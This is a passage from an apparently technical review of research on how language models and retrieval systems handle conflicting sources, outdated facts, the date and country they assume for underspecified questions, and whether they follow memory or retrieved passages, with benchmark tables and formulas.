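This model gained 21 points overall from being told the true category. When each row is weighted by its number of queries, about 13 of those points come from conflicting opinions, where the plain prompt did very badly. Fewer than 4 come from the complementary and outdated categories, the ones that matter for questions with a missing place or date. The row for outdated information and misinformation improved least, plausibly because telling the model that some sources are old doesn't identify which ones.

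Cattan and colleagues also read 40 of this model's failures. On complementary queries, the most common mistake was to give only one of the correct answers. For "Who has the biggest airport?", one response named the largest by land area but left out the busiest by passengers. On outdated queries, its mistake was often to hedge or list several answers when only one was current.

People can apply these categories fairly consistently. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, used the same five types for a new benchmark of 736 examples. Their reviewers agreed on the type 94.8% of the time when screening the benchmark and 83.5% of the time on the separate training data. The first figure may be inflated because the reviewers were also deciding which examples to keep. Both figures are still well above the models' scores on CONFLICTS, which suggests that vague categories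 aren't the main reason for the models' mistakes.

### Sorting without a text-generating model

If the right response depends on the type of conflict, a search system would have to identify the type for every query, and calling a large model each time is slow and expensive. In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*) tested 11 cheaper decision models on 406 of the CONFLICTS queries, with the original definitions. A decision model reads the query and the sources and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, without writing any text.

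The eleven decision models named the right category for 50.0% to 67.0% of queries, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.0% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ten of the eleven matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those that weren't free cost 1/4 to 1/39 as much. Sending only the least certain quarter of queries to Gemini 3.8 Flash brought eight of the eleven to a statistical tie with it. With 406 queries, though, a tie doesn't rule out a difference of a few points.

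Khatri and colleagues also split the decision into yes/no questions. One was whether all the answers could be correct, which is close to the test at the start of this section. All 11 models did significantly worse this way than when they chose directly among the five categories. One of them, Jev 1.13, answered "yes" for contested topics almost as often as for complementary answers, and put 89 of the 102 contested queries in the complementary category. This was partly defensible, because "fasting helps some diabetics" and "doctors advise diabetics against fasting" can both be true. A compatibility test needs each claim in full, including the conditions it assumes, and search results often leave those conditions out.

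Removing every date, or adding a label for how recent each source was, made no significant difference to accuracy in any of 22 tests, although the researchers had expected publication dates to help models spot outdated sources. They think the models pick up on wording such as "former" and "as of", and on the differing values themselves. This partly answers the objection about undated passages, since a model can apparently notice that some sources are old without seeing a date. The tests did not measure whether it can then choose the current one.

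Khatri and colleagues' rerun of the answering experiment also casts doubt on the size of the 24-point gain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the answers, supplying the true category raised the share of expected responses from 87.9% to 95.3%, whereas Cattan and colleagues had reported a rise from 65.7% to 88.0% for the same model. Khatri and colleagues attribute the difference to a more lenient judge, which left less room for improvement. Supplying categories predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash instead added 3.7 points according to this judge and nothing according to a second one. For outdated queries, the true category raised the share from 72.7% to 87.3%, but that is a difference of eight queries out of 55.

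*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) also handles conflicts without a category for compatible answers. It compares retrieved passages two at a time and labels each pair as a factual conflict, a temporal conflict, an opinion conflict or no conflict. A small classifier labels most pairs and passes those it labels with low confidence to a language model. For a factual conflict, the system ranks the sources by authority, recency and three other criteria, and relies on the most credible. For a temporal conflict, it prefers the newest source and notes the change over time. For an opinion conflict, it presents every view.

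The Soto question fits this scheme well, but the scheme has no category for the question about states. If the system labels the American and Nigerian pages a factual conflict, it will favour one page and may drop a correct answer. If it labels them an opinion conflict, it will keep both answers but present them as if historians disagreed about when Nigeria last created a state.

This is probably common. Wang and colleagues detected more than one conflict in about 68% of their 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which have several valid answers each. Their classifier labelled the conflict type correctly 65.7% of the time on these questions, compared with 74.3% on their own test set, where GPT-4o had planted the conflicts. The full system answered 65.8% of the AmbigQA questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best alternative they tried, but this score doesn't separate responses that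 gave every valid answer from responses that gave only one.

### Correct answers that count as mistakes

Scoring against one reference answer doesn't distinguish a false answer from one that is true for another place or date. Zhang and Choi measured this difference on SituatedQA by scoring the same responses twice. The strict score counts an answer only if it matches the reference for the intended place or date. The looser score counts it if it matches the reference for any place or date the annotators covered for that question. If the intended place is Nigeria and the system answers "1959", which matches only the reference for another place or date, it gets no credit on the strict score and full credit on the looser one.

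| System and question | Place: intended answer | Place: any annotated answer | Time: intended answer | Time: any annotated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, question unchanged | 6.1% | 22.6% | 19.4% | 28.1% |
| Retrieval, place or date added to the question | 25.0% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 26.4% |
| Memory only, question unchanged | 7.1% | 25.1% | 16.2% | 24.0% |

On questions that left out the place, the unmodified retrieval system gave the intended answer 6.1% of the time and an answer that was right for some place 22.6% of the time. Nearly three quarters of its correct answers were therefore for the wrong place, as expected for a system that was never given the place. Anyone who looked only at the 6.1% would conclude that the system could answer almost none of the questions. Even the 22.6% is an underestimate, because annotators usually covered no more than three places per question.

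Adding the place to the question raised the strict score by about 19 points and the looser one by only 8, so much of the improvement came from picking the answer that fit the place from several true ones. The gap is smaller for time, partly because 400 of the 2,795 time questions have answers that don't depend on the date.

All of these scores look low because exact match is strict. When the researchers answered 100 place questions themselves, they scored 34.0%. More than half of the place questions have answers that include a date or other time expression, which exact match rejects if the format differs.

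Later work has not always reported both scores. *MTGER* (2023), which presents a method for reasoning about time in documents, uses SituatedQA's time questions and reports only the strict score. That is reasonable for a system that receives the date, but the strict score can't distinguish an answer that is correct for a different year from one the model made up.

### Shared names, and clear questions with disagreeing sources

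Different answers can also be compatible because two people have the same name, even when the question isn't missing a date or place. In that case, the reading $r$ differs. *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) introduces WhoQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia entries that share a name. One question asks for the occupation of George Washington, who may be the president, an inventor or a jazz trombonist. The dataset has 5,152 questions with up to eight different answers each, and a response is correct only if it includes all of them.

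Models were usually right when given one passage at a time. GPT-3.5 got 97.9% right that way, 36.0% when given all the passages together, and 58.9% when the prompt also warned that the answers conflicted. Llama 3 70B got 83.8% right with all the passages and no warning, so the difficulty varies a great deal between models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

The order of the passages also matters. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each passage contributed to a response. In questions about shared names, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the total contribution for Llama 3.1 8B. There were about three passages per question, so an even split would have given each roughly a third.

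*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset that combines shared names with real contradictions. In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor. A third document, which the researchers altered, says that the basketball player was born in 1998. The first two are compatible, but the third contradicts the first, so a system has to work out who each document is about before it can compare the years. A system that starts by preferring the majority or the most credible source could discard the correct answer about the professor.

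RAMDocs has 500 such queries, with 2.2 valid answers on average and up to two altered documents each. A response has to include every valid answer and none of the false ones. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 32.6%. It scored 54.2% on the dataset that RAMDocs extends, which has shared names but no planted falsehoods. Having a separate copy of the model defend each document in a debate raised the RAMDocs score only to 34.4%.

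QACC covers the opposite case, in which sources disagree even though the question is meant to be clear. Models did worse on the 25% of its questions whose Google results led to different answers. GPT-4o-mini matched the reference answer 42.5% of the time when the results conflicted and 54.1% when they didn't. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 35.8% and 53.1%.

The 25% measures how often answers differ, not how often they contradict each other. Liu and colleagues count a question as having conflicting contexts whenever two results lead to different answers, $a_i \neq a_j$, even if those answers assume different dates, places or readings of the question. Some of the differences are probably compatible answers that the ambiguity filter missed. For instance, the 2003 date for Kendrick Lamar's first album may refer to a mixtape he made as a teenager, in which case the answer depends on what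 counts as an album. Evidence from CONFLICTS, which includes queries from QACC, also suggests this, since its annotators found a false source in only five of all 458 queries.

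## The date and place a model assumes when the question gives none

When a question leaves out its date or place, the answer still fits some date and place, so researchers can find out what a model assumes by checking which date or place its answers fit.

### The year a model takes as the present

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) inferred the year a model assumes from the verb tense it predicts. They tested 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They gave each model phrases such as "In 1960 there", with years from 1950 to 2050, and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year in which the present and future forms were more probable as the model's current year. On average, that year was 0.85 years away from the end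 of the model's training text.

The training text seems to determine which year a model assumes. The OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, were trained on two bodies of text in turn. After the second, the assumed year had moved from 2021 to 2023 in the model with 1 billion parameters and from 2022 to 2024 in the one with 7 billion. Counting how often each year occurs with each tense in the two bodies of text showed a similar shift.

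Asking directly for the year gives a different result. After training on the second body of text, the two base models named years that averaged 2011 and 2016, although their text ran to the end of 2023. Training on example conversations made both answer 2023 every time, the most common year in those conversations. When the researchers shifted all the years in the conversations, the stated year shifted too, but the year implied by the model's grammar stayed at 2020 for every target year before 2020.

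Putting the year in the prompt worked in the same uneven way. A small OLMo 2 model trained to expect the year there repeated it correctly for 94.6% of 351 test years, but its verb tenses matched the year for only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the newer models, scored 100% and 53.3% on the same two measures.

Neither year predicts which office holder a model will name. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked models for the latest instance of recurring events. For example, naming PyeongChang as the last Winter Olympics host would imply that the model assumes a year between 2018 and 2021. The answers did not clearly indicate any one current year. A model apparently does not answer all factual questions as of a single date, and each fact can be current as of a different year.

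Models' statements about their own knowledge cutoffs are also unreliable. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while its developer, Anthropic, gives January 2025. Claude 3 Opus gave a cutoff in 2021, about two years too early.

### How an older fact beats a newer one

Training text covers many years, and a model adjusts its parameters a little for every passage. If thousands of articles name one coach and a few dozen name the successor, the model learns about both, but much more about the first. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through six stages of its training and found that how often a fact appears in the text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it.

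An older fact has usually had longer to accumulate mentions. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the example of Argentina as men's football world champions, which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model trained on text up to the end of 2026 would have about four years of articles naming Argentina as champions and only a few months of articles naming the new ones. Training text probably also covers the last months before a cutoff less fully because people go on writing about an event for years after it happens.

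This could explain why the model in the Soto example recalled the Padres and not his 2024 team, the Yankees. Either the model never learned that Soto joined the Yankees, or it learned both teams and is more likely to recall the Padres. If it never learned the fact, a document has to supply it, but if it learned both, adding a date to the question might be enough for the model to recall the Yankees.

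### Parametric temporal conflict

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to tell these two cases apart. They use the name parametric temporal conflict for a conflict within memory in which the model has the newer fact but prefers the older one. Let $q$ be the question without a date, $c$ a date added to it, and $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ the two answers. The definition has two parts:

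$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q),$$

$$P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c).$$

The model assigns a higher probability to the older answer when given no date, but a much higher probability to the newer answer when given a date on which that answer is true.

A model could meet both conditions while giving both names very low probabilities, because each condition only compares two probabilities. The researchers therefore kept a case only if the newer name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token when the question included the date (a typical probability of about 5% or more per token). In the other cases, they treated the newer fact as missing from the model. Changing the threshold to −2.5 or −3.5 did not change the models' ranking.

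Hossain and colleagues collected 8,746 changes of office holder from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The changes took place between 2010 and 2024 and covered heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Automatic checks kept only cases where the new holder directly succeeded the old one, and where the old one had served long enough to be represented in training text. Nobody checked the records by hand before the experiments, though the researchers released a sample of 200 for others to audit. They turned each record into an undated question ("Who is the head coach of…?") and a dated one ("As of 2021, who was the head coach of…?").

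They tested four small open-weight base models from 2024:

| Model | Conflicts, as a share of cases that passed the filter | Number of conflicts | Newer name recovered by a date prefix | Newer name recovered by asking for the current fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.1% | 101 | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1% | 248 | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 481 | 79.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 596 | 80.5% | 19.3% |

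By definition, every conflict in the table is a case where the "As of" question already brought out the newer name. The date prefix is a different wording, such as "In 2021:" before the undated question. The recovery figures of 61% to 81% therefore show that the effect usually survives a change of wording, but in 19% to 39% of cases it does not.

Telling the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked far less well than giving it a date. That fits the results on the current year, since the word "current" is little help to a model that can't reliably identify the year.

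These conflicts also explain only a small part of the outdated answers. Without a date, each model preferred the older office holder in 53% to 54% of all 8,746 cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. The 596 conflicts for Llama 3.1 8B make up about 13% of the cases where it preferred the older name, and the share for the smallest model is about 2%. In the rest, the newer name failed the filter or adding the date did not clearly lead the model to it. Many of the outdated answers in this data probably occurred because the models did not know the answer.

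Conflict rates were highest for heads of state in every model, ranging from 6.6% to 23.5%. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes that happened in 2020 and 2021. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a later cutoff, also had many conflicts for changes from 2022 to 2024. Of the 1,287 cases that were conflicts in at least one model, only six were conflicts in all four, so a list of risky questions for one model would be of little use for another.

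### What happens inside the model

To find out where in the model the older answer prevails, Hossain and colleagues used activation patching. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (28 or 32 in these models), and each layer passes on a list of numbers for every token. They ran the dated question and saved these numbers. Then they ran the undated question and replaced only the last token's numbers at a single layer with the saved ones.

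At the layer where the swap worked best, it changed the answer to the newer name in 72% to 85% of conflict cases. The best layers were in the upper part of the network, such as layers 22 to 27 in both Qwen models. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the preference for the older fact is located in a limited region of the network. Near the top, though, the numbers for the last token probably already encode most of the model's upcoming answer. If so, the swap transfers the answer itself and not just the effect of the date.

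A second test avoids some of this problem. The researchers averaged the difference that adding a date makes to the numbers, added that average to the undated run, and compared the effect with that of a random change of the same size. The averaged change recovered 61.7% of conflicts in Qwen 2.5 7B, against 17.7% for the random one. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (38.2% against 31.2%) and Mistral 7B (29.3% against 24.1%). The evidence for a specific "use the newer fact" direction is good for the Qwen models and weak for the other two.

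All these recovery figures come from questions the researchers already knew were conflicts. When they trained a detector to find conflicts from the model's internal numbers, it scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Applying the change only where the detector found a conflict recovered 3% to 8% of the conflicts.

The experiments also left out chat models, because the researchers expected chat training to obscure what the base model had stored. The results for base models come from comparing the probabilities the models gave to two supplied names. When the models wrote freely, they often produced something that wasn't a name, and no method consistently brought out the newer name. The study therefore shows that the phenomenon exists, but it does not estimate how often a user of a chat assistant would encounter it.

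### Why newer documents are not enough

If the newer fact is missing, the obvious remedy is to retrieve a newer document. Zhang and Choi tested this in 2021 with questions whose answers they had checked that February. For 267 of the questions, the answer had not changed since 2018, the year they give for the collection of Natural Questions. For the other 209, it had. Their retrieval system was DPR, which had learned from the Natural Questions answers, and their memory-only system was BART. They scored both by exact match:

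| System | Latest text available | Answer unchanged since 2018 | Answer changed since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Wikipedia, December 2018 | 27.3% | 7.2% |
| Retrieval | Wikipedia, February 2021 | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| Retrieval, retrained on newer answers | Wikipedia, February 2021 | 28.1% | 17.2% |
| Memory only | Training text to February 2019 | 28.8% | 5.3% |
| Memory only, retrained on newer answers | Training text to February 2019 | 28.1% | 6.7% |

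Replacing the 2018 Wikipedia with the 2021 version produced nine more correct answers out of 209, and retraining produced another twelve. After both changes, the system still scored 11 points lower on questions whose answers had changed than on those whose answers had not.

DPR copies its answer out of a retrieved passage, so it can't repeat an old fact from memory. The error must come from which passages it ranks highly or which words it picks from them. A 2021 copy of Wikipedia still has many old answers, in articles about earlier seasons, governments and records, and a system trained on 2018 answers may have learned to favor them. Lewis and colleagues had seen much better results with a new copy of Wikipedia, but their questions covered only national leaders, whose names are easy to find.

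Zhang and Choi also tested whether systems could tell the current answer from the previous one. The retrieval system gave the current answer to 19.5% of undated questions and the previous answer to 6.2%. Adding the word "previously" raised the rate of previous answers only to 6.4%, and retraining raised it to 11.3%. These results show that systems do not always favor older facts. More than half of the current answers in the comparison above had been true since before 2018, so they also had the advantage of appearing often.

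A more recent experiment removes the problem of finding the right passage. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) concerns AI agents that store statements and look them up later. The researchers kept the latest statement of a fact in the model's input and replaced an unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the same fact. This made both models they tested less accurate, and every time it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had given the obsolete value. The obsolete values often matched well-known facts while the updates were invented, so the models' own memory may have tipped the balance. (How far a model accepts a passage that contradicts its memory is the subject of the next section.)

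### Which country a model assumes

Time has an obvious default, which models apply badly, but place has none. Zhang and Choi expected models to assume the countries people ask about most. They gave their retrieval system questions with the place removed, then checked which place's answer it gave. It gave the United States answer on 23.8% of the 42 questions that had a United States answer. The match rate was 10.0% for India, 5.9% for other places that came up at least five times in the data, and 2.9% for rarer places.

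They conclude that the models were heavily biased towards the United States and India. The evidence for the United States is fairly good, but the 10.0% for India is two correct answers out of 20, which could easily be chance.

Even when the question named the place, both systems did worse on rare places than on common ones. The memory-only system correctly answered 19.2% of questions about common places and 9.2% of questions about rare ones. The retrieval system's accuracy dropped less, from 27.5% to 22.1%. A model may therefore miss the answer for a small country because it assumed a different country or because it never learned the fact.

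Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested 32 newer models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They wrote 44 questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" and had annotators translate them into 12 languages, with answers for 49 countries and other places. The translators had to keep the questions general. In Hebrew, for example, they used the ordinary word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", which would have revealed the country.

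A US answer does not prove that a model assumed the United States. In Indonesian, "21" is the correct reply to a question about the legal drinking age, because Indonesia and the United States have the same limit. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of local answers that happen to match the US one:

$$B_{US} = P(\text{reply includes the US answer}) - P(\text{local answer equals the US answer}).$$

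In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of replies contained the US answer, but only 26% of the local answers matched the US answer. The difference averaged 24 percentage points, ranging from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4.

Much of that difference came from replies that mentioned the United States as well as the right place. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the correct local answer and added the US one. In another 8.7%, it gave an answer that was valid for one country where people speak the language but also matched the US answer, such as "911" for a question in Spanish, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. Only 6.5% of replies replaced the local answer with the US one, as when a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the US Constitution of 1787.

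Models also favoured some countries over others that share the same language. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they favoured the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The logarithm of a country's population explained 41% of the variation.

Questions from real users gave lower rates. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini 3.1 English questions that people had typed into chatbots. They counted a reply as biased if it used US laws, institutions or norms when the question gave no sign of a country. This happened in 9.13% of replies without web search and 13.13% with it. Many of the questions, on subjects such as relationships or nutrition, have little to do with any country, so the rate for place-dependent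 questions is probably higher.

Gemini was the only one of the three models whose US bias fell significantly with web search. The study can't show whether search results made the other models' replies more American or whether the apparent rise is noise.

### How the language of the question shifts the country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, compared English with Chinese. They wrote 60 short prompts about law and public services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", with no country in any of them. Seven models, four American and three Chinese, answered each prompt in both languages. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 replies by the country whose rules they used, and a second annotator gave the same label to 83% of a sample. The table shows the percentage of replies that used each country's rules:

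| Models and language | US rules, no instruction | China's rules, no instruction | US rules, one answer required | China's rules, one answer required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models, English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 69.6 | 0.8 |
| American models, Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
| Chinese models, English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 81.1 | 0.6 |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 5.6 | 46.1 |

The language of the prompt mattered much more than where the model came from. When the researchers didn't ask for a single answer, most English replies compared several countries or kept to general principles. With that instruction, 74.5% of all English replies used US rules and 53.3% of all Chinese replies used China's. Most of the other Chinese replies stayed general. A Chinese speaker in Canada who asks about unemployment insurance could therefore easily get China's rules.

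The prompts were noun phrases rather than questions people had typed, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in practice. The Chinese wording may also carry its own associations, and companies may add hidden instructions to their models. But the effect went in the same direction in all seven models, so a quirk of one company's product is unlikely to explain it.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) covers far more languages. It has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, many of them from school, university and professional exams, each with an English translation. One category is "region-conditional" questions, whose correct answer changes with the region, such as those about speed limits and voting ages. This is close to what earlier sections call place-dependent questions, but it also includes disputed history and other matters on which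 national curricula differ. GPT-5.5 assigned the categories and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample.

The accuracy of five models (%) shows how much the original language helps:

| Model | Region-conditional, original language | Region-conditional, English | Same answer everywhere, original language | Same answer everywhere, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7 | 69.7 | 81.1 | 75.5 |
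| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 71.6 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.8 | 64.4 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.9 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 72.1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8.2 points lower on region-conditional questions in English than in their original language, but only 1 point lower on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics. For all 23 models that Romanou and colleagues list by category, the original language's advantage over English was greater on region-conditional questions, though the difference was usually smaller than for Claude Opus 4.7. This is what one would expect if models use the language as a clue to the country and lose that clue in translation.

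Another possible explanation is that models recall a local fact better in the language in which they read about it. Translation lowered the scores of three of the four commercial models even more on questions about local customs, food and historical figures. Those questions have one fixed answer, so the model doesn't have to guess the country.

Romanou and colleagues left region-conditional questions out of their analysis of missing knowledge because a model that gave a wrong answer might have answered for the wrong country. They didn't measure how often that happened, and multiple-choice scores can't show it unless one of the wrong options is the correct answer for another country.

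### Where the default comes from

A system's default date or place can come from its training, how it ranks documents, or the location its search tool uses. Researchers have measured some of these sources much more than others.

**Training.** The evidence for time is direct, because researchers could count years and tenses in OLMo 2's training text and compare the counts with the model. No study here does the same for place. Wang and Suresh suggest, as a possible explanation, that English web text is mostly about American institutions and Chinese web text about mainland ones, but they say their experiment cannot test this.

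Training models to follow instructions also contributes to US bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with instruction-trained versions and found more US bias in the trained version in every model family. The trained versions tended to list more answers per question, and the increase in answers correlated with the increase in US bias (0.95). The extra answer was often the American one. However, the same training made models fairer between countries that share a language.

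A search system may also favour newer documents, or documents about larger countries, before the answering model reads anything. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tests for a date preference in systems where a language model ranks the results. It gives the model two passages that people rated equally relevant and has it choose one. It then dates the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and checks whether the model changes its choice. A ranker that favours newer dates would in effect treat every question as being about the present, which helps with the question about Soto but hurts with one about the 2016 season.

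For place, the effect of ranking hasn't been separated from other effects, because Zhang and Choi's results by country come from the whole retrieval system. Their memory-only system showed a similar pattern, with 10.0% for India, 6.4% for other common places and 4.6% for rare ones, which suggests that ranking wasn't the main cause of the pattern in the retrieval system.

**The search tool's location.** A search tool can receive a location from the user's settings or infer one from the network connection. *Location, Location, Generation* tests the two separately. One experiment sent questions to ChatGPT from a single network while changing the city in the tool's settings, and collected 24,000 answers. Another left the setting empty and changed the connection, using the researchers' own in Canada and others that appeared to come from New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The differences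 in cited sources described earlier show that the declared location affects what the system reads, but comparing sources can't show whether it makes the answers more accurate.

*The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) similarly treats the query's language and the connection's apparent location as separate factors in product recommendations. The two factors point to different places when someone living in one country asks in the language of another.

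A stored location can also affect replies to prompts that have nothing to do with place. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested such prompts with and without a user's location supplied alongside them. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned places in 0.04% of replies without the location and in 31.7% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned places in 8.8% of replies with a location. Even a location field that read "Unknown" raised the rate by up to 72 times, so it may be better to leave the field out when the user's location is unknown.

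## Whether the model follows its memory or the retrieved passage

If a model recalls the Padres and the retrieved passage names the Mets, its answer can follow either one. Since 2021, researchers have measured which one models follow, mostly using passages altered to contain a false answer. Some found that models often ignored the passage, and others found that models gave the passage's answer almost every time. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers trained the model, how many passages it received and what instructions the prompt contained.

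### Swapping the name in the passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, designed the experiment that most later work starts from. They took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of that answer in the accompanying passage with a random answer of the same type from the dataset. For "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model that still answered "Germany" must have relied on memory, since the passage no longer supported that answer.

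Their main models were versions of T5 that they had trained on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly with the original passage. Let $p_o$ be the share of these questions for which it still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ the share for which it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

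The ratio leaves out the many responses that match neither answer. In one set of results, the model gave the original answer 17% of the time, the substitute 47% and something else 36%. The ratio was therefore 27%, but the model followed the passage 47% of the time, not 73%. Some of the other responses were inventions. Asked what "el pollo loco" means, with a passage altered to give the answer "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

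Larger models relied on memory more. On questions the model had trained on or whose answers had appeared in training, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the 60-million-parameter T5 to 50% or more for the 11-billion-parameter version. Longpre and colleagues also swapped people with different numbers of Wikipedia page views into the passages. The model gave the substitute more often when the person was well known, and more often gave the original answer or a third one when the person was obscure.

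These effects depended on whether the answer to a test question had also appeared in the model's question-answering training set. The ratio was 27.1% when it had and 1.5% when it had not. In the second group, the fame of the substitute also made no clear difference. So the experiment mostly measured memory of the training questions, whereas the Padres answer would come from years of ordinary sports coverage.

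### Early results that pointed the other way

A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with a model that reads up to 100 passages at once, and replaced the answer in all of them. On Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 14.1% for a version trained and tested with one passage and 3.6% with 100. On TriviaQA, it fell from 34.8% to 8.5%.

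Their explanation is that a model learns during training how useful passages are. A single retrieved passage contained the right answer for 48.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, so a model trained with one passage often had to answer from memory. A set of 100 passages contained the answer 88.7% of the time, so copying usually worked. Longpre and colleagues had similarly found that the less relevant the passages were in training, the more the model later ignored the passage it was given.

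But a model can copy an answer from a passage that no longer supports it. Chen and colleagues also changed verbs, so that a sentence about the Buffalo Bills winning their division in 1995 became one in which they "did not win" or "will win" it. When they changed every sentence containing the answer across 100 passages, the model still gave the original answer to 71% of questions after a negation and 87% after a switch to the future tense. Such a model might well take a report that a player will join a team next season as evidence that he plays there now.

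Memory mattered more when the passages disagreed. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. They conclude that models use memory to break ties. They found that the original answer had less of an advantage when the competing one was realistic, such as an answer from an outdated copy of Wikipedia. Tests that substitute random names therefore probably overstate how strongly memory would compete with a genuine older or newer answer.

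### Why following the passage is not one skill

Longpre and colleagues treated the substitute as the ideal response, because they wanted a system whose answers match the documents it retrieves. Other researchers count the same behaviour as a mistake. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on passages with altered drug doses, sports records, dates and names, and measured how often they gave a false passage's answer when their memory was correct. GPT-4o did so 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When memory was wrong and the passage right, both gave the passage's answer about 90% of the time.

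Neither goal fits an underspecified question, though both make sense for some systems. A real passage may be true for a date or place other than the asker's, while a substituted name is false for every date and place. A model that recalls the Padres should follow a 2026 passage about the Mets. A model whose training text runs into 2026 should rely on its memory if the search returns a match report from 2023. An American who asks when states were last created should get the answer 1959 even if the search returns a page about Nigeria.

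A model that always follows the passage gets the first of these right and the other two wrong. A single rate of following the passage therefore shows little about how well a model handles such questions. Comparing two rates is more informative:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{follows} \mid \text{passage true}) - P(\text{follows} \mid \text{passage false}).$$

The gap between how often a model follows true passages and how often it follows false ones is zero if the model always or never follows the passage. In ClashEval, the gap was about 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and 59 for Claude Opus. Part of it comes from the study's design, which paired true passages with wrong memories and false passages with correct ones. The gap also depends only on whether a passage is true, not on whether it is true for the asker's date and place.

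Wu and colleagues found that models were less likely to follow a passage when they gave their remembered answer a high probability, or when the value in the passage was far from that answer, such as a dose ten times too large. Neither factor helps much when a fact has changed, because a model can be very confident of an outdated answer and the new answer can be just as plausible, as with the Mets and the Padres.

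### True and false passages about stable and changed facts

Mutability, or how likely a fact is to change, might help a model choose between its memory and the passage. Birthplaces don't change, so a passage that contradicts a remembered birthplace is probably wrong. Players change teams, so a passage naming a new team may be newer than the model's training data. Wallat and colleagues tested whether models use this cue. They took from Wikidata about 2,400 stable facts and a similar number that had changed in 2025, then had a language model, Qwen-3-14B, write a short true passage and a short false one for each. They prompted the tested models to assess the passage critically and not to "default to using the context just because it's provided".

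Two of the four combinations directly test whether a model uses the cue. If it does, it should reject a false passage about a stable fact and accept a true passage about a changed one. GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct new answer 63.7% of the time when it had a true passage about a changed fact. When it had a false passage about a stable fact, it gave the false answer 57.8% of the time. The five smaller reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning before they answer) did so 58.6% to 94.0% of the time.

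The 57.8% includes many questions for which the model had no correct memory. When GPT-OSS-120B had answered correctly without a passage, a single paragraph of invented text still led it to give the false answer about a stable fact 43.0% of the time, compared with 77.4% when it had not answered correctly. Wallat and colleagues call the effect of knowing the answer small, which fits some of the smaller models better than GPT-OSS-120B.

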